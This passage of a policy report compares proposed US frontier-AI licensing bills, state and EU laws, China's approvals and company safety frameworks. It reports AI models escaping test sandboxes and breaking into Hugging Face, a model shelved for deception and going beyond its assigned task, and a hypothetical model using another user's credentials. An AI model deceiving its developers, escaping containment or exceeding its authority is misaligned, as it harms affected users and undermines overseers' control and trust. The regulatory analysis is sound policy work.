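The benefits are ten times the expected damage, so the model would pass. A more useful model could therefore lawfully be more dangerous. Rocket launch operators, by contrast, can't offset expected casualties against the value of their satellites. The verifier would also have to estimate two very uncertain figures. The developer knows most about the likely benefits and would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them. Hashim and colleagues say the revised FRONTIER still has no binding federal safety standards.

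The July text requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". This covers theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Medicare breach did far less harm than that, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if an agent that exceeds its task counts as a "loss of control", a phrase the bill's definitions don't explain. A lower threshold for reporting would help, because the warnings a regulator most needs come from break-ins that do little damage.

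SAFE has the most novel condition for a regulator to check. It would let CAISI order companies to "specify" and then obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building the models. CAISI could also require companies to maintain specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

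The wording partly avoids the problem of defining a general limit on growth, because it suggests that each company would propose bounds for its own work and then have to keep to them, as a British nuclear operator must keep to the limits in its safety case. An inspector could check a company's tests against the company's own figure. But a company might propose a bound so generous that it never applied, so CAISI would need power to reject one. The oversight power also avoids having to define self-improving AI, the difficulty that Lorica raised. Instead, a rule would have to set out how much a person must read and decide before the oversight is "meaningful". That is easier to settle in writing, though companies would surely dispute the answer.

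A permanent ban on superintelligence is the hardest measure to check. The government would have to recognise a superintelligent model before anyone had finished building one, and a developer might not know in advance which training run would produce it. The permits are therefore likely to have most of the practical effect, because officials can at least check whether a company kept within the compute, tests and staffing its permit allowed.

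### Changing the rules in time

The July version of FRONTIER lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This makes sense for revenue and spending, since inflation and cheaper borrowing could draw in companies that pose little danger, but it is a serious mistake for compute. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, new models as dangerous as today's will soon fall outside the law. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, but lowering the compute threshold would require a new act of Congress.

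The bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total, which closes one of the gaps in older thresholds. But a start-up that slightly retrains somebody else's published model might have to include the compute of the original training run, and so unintentionally become a frontier developer after a few days' work. The Under Secretary's rules would need to make clear that such a start-up has to file at most a short report.

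Developers could change their own duties more easily than the regulator could. A large developer would have to comply with its safety framework, but it could rewrite the framework without approval, even to weaken a safeguard, and publish a justification up to 30 days later. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would limit these changes and would be due within 180 days of enactment. That deadline is optimistic, because review and public comment alone can take longer for an ordinary federal rule.

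SAFE is much slower. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the same halving rate, the compute needed for a given capability would by then have fallen by a factor of:

2^(18/8) ≈ 4.8

Most of the models at the frontier when the president signed the bill would probably have been replaced before its standards applied to anything.

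There is a reasonable case for some delay, because CAISI would have to write standards, hire evaluators whom AI companies also want to hire, and arrange secure access to each developer. Rushed rules might be poor. But several useful duties don't depend on these preparations. Within weeks of a law's passage, a developer can check that its test environments have no internet connection, keep records and report break-ins. Congress could start those duties after 60 or 90 days and leave 18 months for the standards on dangerous capabilities.

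The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a faster timetable, giving the Energy Department 90 days to set up its programme. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would give developers an incentive to lobby Congress in the final year to let it lapse.

### Preventing abuse of the power

MONITOR would give officials the most opportunities to favour one company over another, because every release would need approval. Unless it required published criteria, reasons for decisions, deadlines and a quick appeal, it would raise the same worries as the June controls and give the same discretion a firmer legal basis.

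Outside verifiers provide some protection against political interference. If a licensed verifier has reported that a model meets the standard, an official who refuses approval for political reasons has to contradict a written technical finding, and a court can compare the refusal with the finding. Under SAFE, the government both tests the model and decides whether to approve it. Its evaluators would depend less on the companies, but a president who wanted a particular result could pressure both the evaluators and the Secretary, who makes the decision. Publishing the evaluators' findings before the Secretary decides would make such pressure easier to detect.

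The bills also differ in how the regulator's head is appointed. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, so the Senate would not vote on the person who licenses and dismisses the verifiers. The Senate does confirm the NRC's five commissioners, no more than three of whom may come from one party. It would also confirm the head of the Cabinet-level department in Sanders' bill, but that person would serve the president directly.

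SAFE's long delay creates another danger. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, so for most of the first 18 months the Secretary could stop a model before the federal standards for judging it were in force. This is uncomfortably close to what happened to Anthropic in June. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the authority as targeted at models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" and subject to due process. The final text should define that phrase clearly enough for a judge to apply it.

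FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk could serve as a starting point. If Commerce had needed to meet it, the department would have had to explain how the Fable 5 jailbreak posed a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage. The definition would have helped Anthropic less than the company might hope, because it excludes publicly available information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's argument that rival models could write the same exploit code would not have met that exclusion, although lawyers could still dispute whether help that any chatbot gives is "publicly available" under another part of the definition.

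### State laws and the chances of passage

MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER would all leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden state law in three functions while letting states regulate deployment, which is narrower than the blanket override in a predecessor bill.

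Supporters of a national rule reasonably object to the cost of complying with different state laws. A developer can't easily train or release a different model for each state, so the strictest state could in practice set the rule for the whole country, and reporting one incident to several authorities in different formats helps nobody. But state laws are a useful backup until a federal regulator has proved effective. Congress could require every authority to accept a single incident report while leaving the states' safety duties in place.

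Other drafts in Washington would take more power from the states. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes negotiations over a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft Anthropic has circulated is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. He also fears that passing a weak law now would prevent a stronger one later.

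Of the three leading bills, only SAFE has sponsors from both parties, and just one of its sponsors is a Republican. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER, though Trahan says they are still talking. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Democrats feared Republicans would use the weeks after the election to push through a bill of their choosing.

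An emergency power may be the provision most likely to pass. All three leading bills contain one, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". It is also the cheapest provision, since it needs few inspectors and costs developers nothing until officials use it. If Congress passed only this power, the government would still have no routine way to discover which model to switch off. It would have to rely on voluntary disclosures, state reports and the chance that an outside researcher finds the fault first, as happened with Fable 5.

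## What a licence adds to voluntary commitments and to ordinary legal duties

Most frontier AI developers work without a licence. They follow safety rules they wrote themselves, and several laws now require them to publish such rules and keep to them. A licence is worth its extra cost only if it achieves something these arrangements can't.

### Company promises and the White House accord

METR proposed company safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company tried one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR compared twelve frameworks. Six of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, contain conditions for halting both development and deployment, while Cohere's contains no conditions for halting either.

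OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a typical example. It tracks three dangers (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends what those safeguards should be, so the company both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it.

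The White House added a second layer of promises on 29 September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
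- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

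Under the dates the White House published on 3 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards to audit against.

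### State and European laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned part of this voluntary practice into law. California requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The duty to comply makes it illegal for a developer to break its own framework, which no company framework could do by itself. According to CSIS, the California and New York laws apply to developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and at least $500 million in annual revenue.

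The three laws differ in their details. Illinois requires independent audits. Legislators in California and New York removed similar duties from their bills, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. New York's normal limit is 72 hours. For Illinois, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the limit as 72 hours, but CSIS gives it as 15 days. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York dropped that protection before its law was signed. None of the three states requires an official to approve a model.

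The European Union's AI Act covers more models because its threshold is lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model that poses systemic risk. Developers must evaluate covered models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

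The Act states these duties in a few broad phrases. The detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Signatories define measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. They must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe, or they can't find anyone qualified. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

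Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these AI models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The power to restrict sales resembles the power to suspend a licence, but developers can start selling a model without the Commission's approval, and the Commission must then justify taking it off the market.

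### China's approvals for public services

China already requires permission to offer some generative AI services to the public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This is legally a filing, but in practice companies wait for clearance. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after the authorities approved it. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had listed 346 cleared services.

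The test is unusually concrete, and an official can check the figures in an afternoon. A technical standard of February 2024 requires the company to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

However, most of the 31 risks in the standard concern what a model writes, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of commercial secrets. The measures also do not cover research and internal use. China requires prior approval, as Western proposals would, but bases it on a standard designed mainly to control content. A model could easily meet that standard and still be dangerous in the ways that worry Western regulators.

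### Six points of comparison

The last column of the table describes a licence for frontier developers with published conditions and a right of appeal.

| Point | Promises and accord | State laws | EU AI Act | China's filing | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The company | The company, on topics the law lists | The Act broadly, the Code in detail | The government | The authority |
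| Approval first | No | No | No | Yes, for public services | Yes |
| Burden of proof | On whoever wants the company to stop | On the state | On the Commission, though the company must document its reasoning | On the company | On the company |
| After a breach | Bad publicity | Fines of up to $1 million or $3 million per violation | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, limits on sale | Orders to correct or suspend the service | Fines, suspension, revocation |
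| Speed of change | Days | Days for a framework, a new law for anything else | Months for the Code, years for the Act | Months | Weeks or months |
| What the public sees | What the company chooses | Frameworks, often redacted, and a report on each new model | Summaries | A list of cleared services | Conditions and reasons |

The largest practical difference a licence makes is to shift the burden of proof from the state to the developer. Suppose a rule allows a model to exceed its instructions in at most 1% of tasks, and in a trial of 400 tasks the model does so five times, or 1.25%. With a trial this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.9%. The state could not prove that the rate is above 1%, nor could the developer prove that it is below 1%. The model could therefore go on the market under an ordinary law but not under a licence.

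Penalties are a weaker argument for licensing than they may seem. The developer in the earlier example earns $50 million a week from its model, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals less than three and a half hours of sales. A court could add up several violations, but it would need a great many. European fines are of a different order. If the developer's worldwide turnover were $20 billion, the maximum would be:

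0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

That penalty equals twelve weeks of the model's revenue, which is what the developer would lose in the twelve-week suspension that made early release unprofitable. If a legislature only wants a penalty large enough to deter developers, it does not need a licensing scheme to impose one.

Voluntary rules are the fastest to change. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By 18 August OpenAI was tightening its test environments and monitoring, sooner than any legislature could have ordered it to. A company can relax its rules just as fast. Under the state laws it has to publish a material change within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's consent to make one.

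### One failed test under each regime

Suppose a developer has finished a model that its own engineers are already using, and runs those 400 tasks just before release. In five of them, the model does something it had no authority to do, including one in which it uses another user's credentials to finish a job.

Under a company framework, the result might have no formal consequence. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks three dangers, and a model going beyond its assigned task is not one of them. If the model is below the High threshold for all three, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to hold it back. According to ailabwatch's newsletter analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High for cyberattacks probably needs protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The accord goes a little further by committing the company to prevent unintended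 access to computer systems and fix what its checkers find, but it sets no deadline for repairs and doesn't forbid release in the meantime.

In California and New York, a developer would break the law by releasing such a model if its own framework rules that out. If the framework doesn't address this, the developer can release the model once it has published a report on it. The developer doesn't have to report the failed test as an incident, because most of the states' incident categories require actual harm, and California's category for models that deceive their developers excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. In Illinois, an auditor would probably find the result, perhaps months after the release.

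A signatory of the European Code would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable before proceeding, and explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office. This improves on the state laws because the company can't stay silent, but the company still makes the decision. If the Commission thought the reasoning poor, it could demand information or restrict the model later. Its power over the engineers' use of the model is less certain, since the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

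In China, the developer would need clearance for a public launch. A bank of questions and answers might contain no tasks in which the model uses tools, so the regulator could clear the model without seeing the fault.

A licensed developer would have to include the failed test in its application, and the authority would refuse consent because the evidence didn't show a rate below 1%. The developer would then repair the model and test it again. About 300 new tasks without a failure would be enough (3 ÷ 300 = 1%). But a licence helps only if it has the right conditions. The specimen release condition, with its 300 hours of attacks, tests how well a model resists people who want to misuse it, and this model might pass. The licence would also need a condition on unauthorised actions and another on internal use, because otherwise the engineers could keep working with the faulty model during the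 repair and retesting.

### Whether developers keep their promises

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims that the three leading developers have backed away from their safety commitments. It doesn't list the changes it is relying on, but readers can check the claim against the developers' frameworks.

OpenAI's record supports the claim fairly well. The second version of its framework, released in April 2025, cut the number of risk levels from four to two. This matters little because the two lower levels had triggered almost nothing, although Mowshowitz's essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that they helped outsiders judge how dangerous a model was. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction by covering harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework.

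A more serious change allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to stay more protective than the competitor, but its standard still depends on the behaviour of the least careful company in the industry.

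The new version also left a gap at Critical, the highest risk level. The first version had barred OpenAI from further developing a model that remained at Critical after its safeguards were in place. The second allows development with sufficient safeguards, but ailabwatch noted that OpenAI hadn't yet specified them. Sixteen months later, in August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach Critical for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) says the company was by then preparing another version of the framework, so it was rewriting its rules just when they were supposed to bind it.

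The evidence against the other two companies is weaker. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that required its stronger security standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that the standard had to guard against. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation weeks later. Neither step abandoned the company's commitments altogether. Still, a tracker of the Seoul promises cited by CSIS gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

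The best evidence in favour of voluntary commitments also comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version planned for October. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting its work to users.

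This was very close to the hypothetical failed test, and OpenAI gave up a major product launch although no known law required it to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also paused frontier training work in August, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox. eWeek adds that the pause included the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. A licensing authority could have required little beyond these steps.

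However, the decision came after a summer of break-ins, when OpenAI had strong reasons to look careful. The next day, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI ignored its safety staff and then deferred to them within a year, under frameworks that permitted both.

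Outsiders also learned little about the decision. OpenAI chose the tests and set the passing standard. Press accounts differ on what it decided: the Winnipeg Free Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes a delay, while others describe a cancellation. A written refusal from an authority would have made the outcome clear and shown the next developer what result counts as failure.

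### The case for stopping short of a licence

A licence delays public access to every new model, including the safe ones, and somebody has to pay the officials who examine the models. Laws like California's impose a much smaller burden, because developers already write most of the documents that such laws demand. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Lighter duties have also been easier to pass. CSIS found that the American state bills with the heaviest duties failed, and that the ones resembling existing industry practice became law.

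The authority would also have to approve models based on tests that often miss problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for very long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". An authority that relied on the original tests would have approved the model, and customers might then have trusted it more than they should have.

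Weak safety tests make the concentration of power worse, because when tests can't show whether a model is safe, the decision depends on officials' judgement, as it did with Fable 5. A law that only requires developers to publish their plans and report incidents gives officials far less power to abuse.

This is a strong case, but the difficulty of measuring safety is also a reason not to release a model. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, an ordinary law lets the developer release it and see what happens, which is reasonable when mistakes are reversible. OpenAI could pause its long-running model because it controlled every copy. It could not have done so if it had published the weights, and no fine would undo an attack that killed thousands of people. When a step can't be reversed, a rule that applies only afterwards comes too late, even if the tests available beforehand are imperfect.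 Some licence conditions, such as the isolation of test environments, don't depend on tests of the model.

The other weakness of transparency laws is that they enforce only what the developer chose to promise. The American state laws do not require a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. ARI makes the same objection to all existing laws, which is too sweeping, because the EU AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks.

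OpenAI itself now wants a firmer requirement. On the day OpenAI confirmed the Astra decision, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company accepted that such documentation can't yet be as rigorous as that for aircraft or reactors. It didn't say that a government should impose the requirement, but a company can impose it only on itself. Competitors could carry on training without it, and under the 2025 framework their conduct might even justify relaxing OpenAI's own safeguards.

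The reply is convincing for steps that nobody can reverse and for the riskiest internal uses, but much less so for an ordinary update to a model that stays on the developer's servers. For such an update, a duty to reduce the risk, backed by fines on the European scale, would probably achieve about as much at lower cost and with less delay.

### Making an existing framework binding

A licence can start from the framework a developer already has. California makes compliance with that framework compulsory, but it does not control changes to it or which document counts as the framework.

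The second problem is that the legal duty may cover only the document a developer writes for regulators, which would leave its stricter practices voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet the Californian law and the European Code. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Companies have good reasons to write a separate document for regulators, but the licence should attach every document that the developer relies on to show that it is safe.

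A condition might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The licensee must comply with the safety documents in the versions attached to this licence. A change that removes a threshold, weakens a safeguard or relaxes a duty because of a competitor's conduct takes effect only when the authority approves it. Before releasing a model, the licensee must run it on at least 400 tasks that the authority has chosen. If the model takes a serious unauthorised action in any of them, the licensee must tell the authority within three days and may not release the model, or give it new tools or permissions inside the company, until the authority consents.

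The first two paragraphs fix which version of the safety framework applies, as any condition that refers to one should. The authority could let a developer adjust its framework to match a careless competitor, but it could first deal with the competitor. The third paragraph fills a gap in the framework and fixes the number of tasks, so that a developer can't avoid bad results by testing less. The fourth adds the consequence that most of the regimes lacked. It also applies inside the company, so it covers the period when a model like GPT-6.1 Astra is finished but unreleased.

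If a licence uses a phrase such as "sufficiently minimized" or "adequate", it needs to name the authority as the judge of whether the developer has met that standard, and include a test wherever one exists.

Attaching frameworks to licences could also penalise the developers with the most demanding frameworks, because they would have more ways to breach their licences than developers with vague ones. Every applicant would therefore be tempted to delete promises before applying. The authority can reduce this temptation by setting a minimum for every framework, such as conditions for halting both development and deployment, which half of the twelve frameworks lacked in December 2025. It can also refuse to attach a version weaker than the one the developer had published a year before applying, unless the developer justifies each deletion.

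The four layers of the White House accord could easily become licence conditions. The licence would require the auditor to send its reports to the authority as well as to the board, and would set a deadline for repairing each serious fault. A company that keeps to the accord's timetable should have its internal team, auditor and board committee at work by February 2027, so these conditions would require very little extra work.
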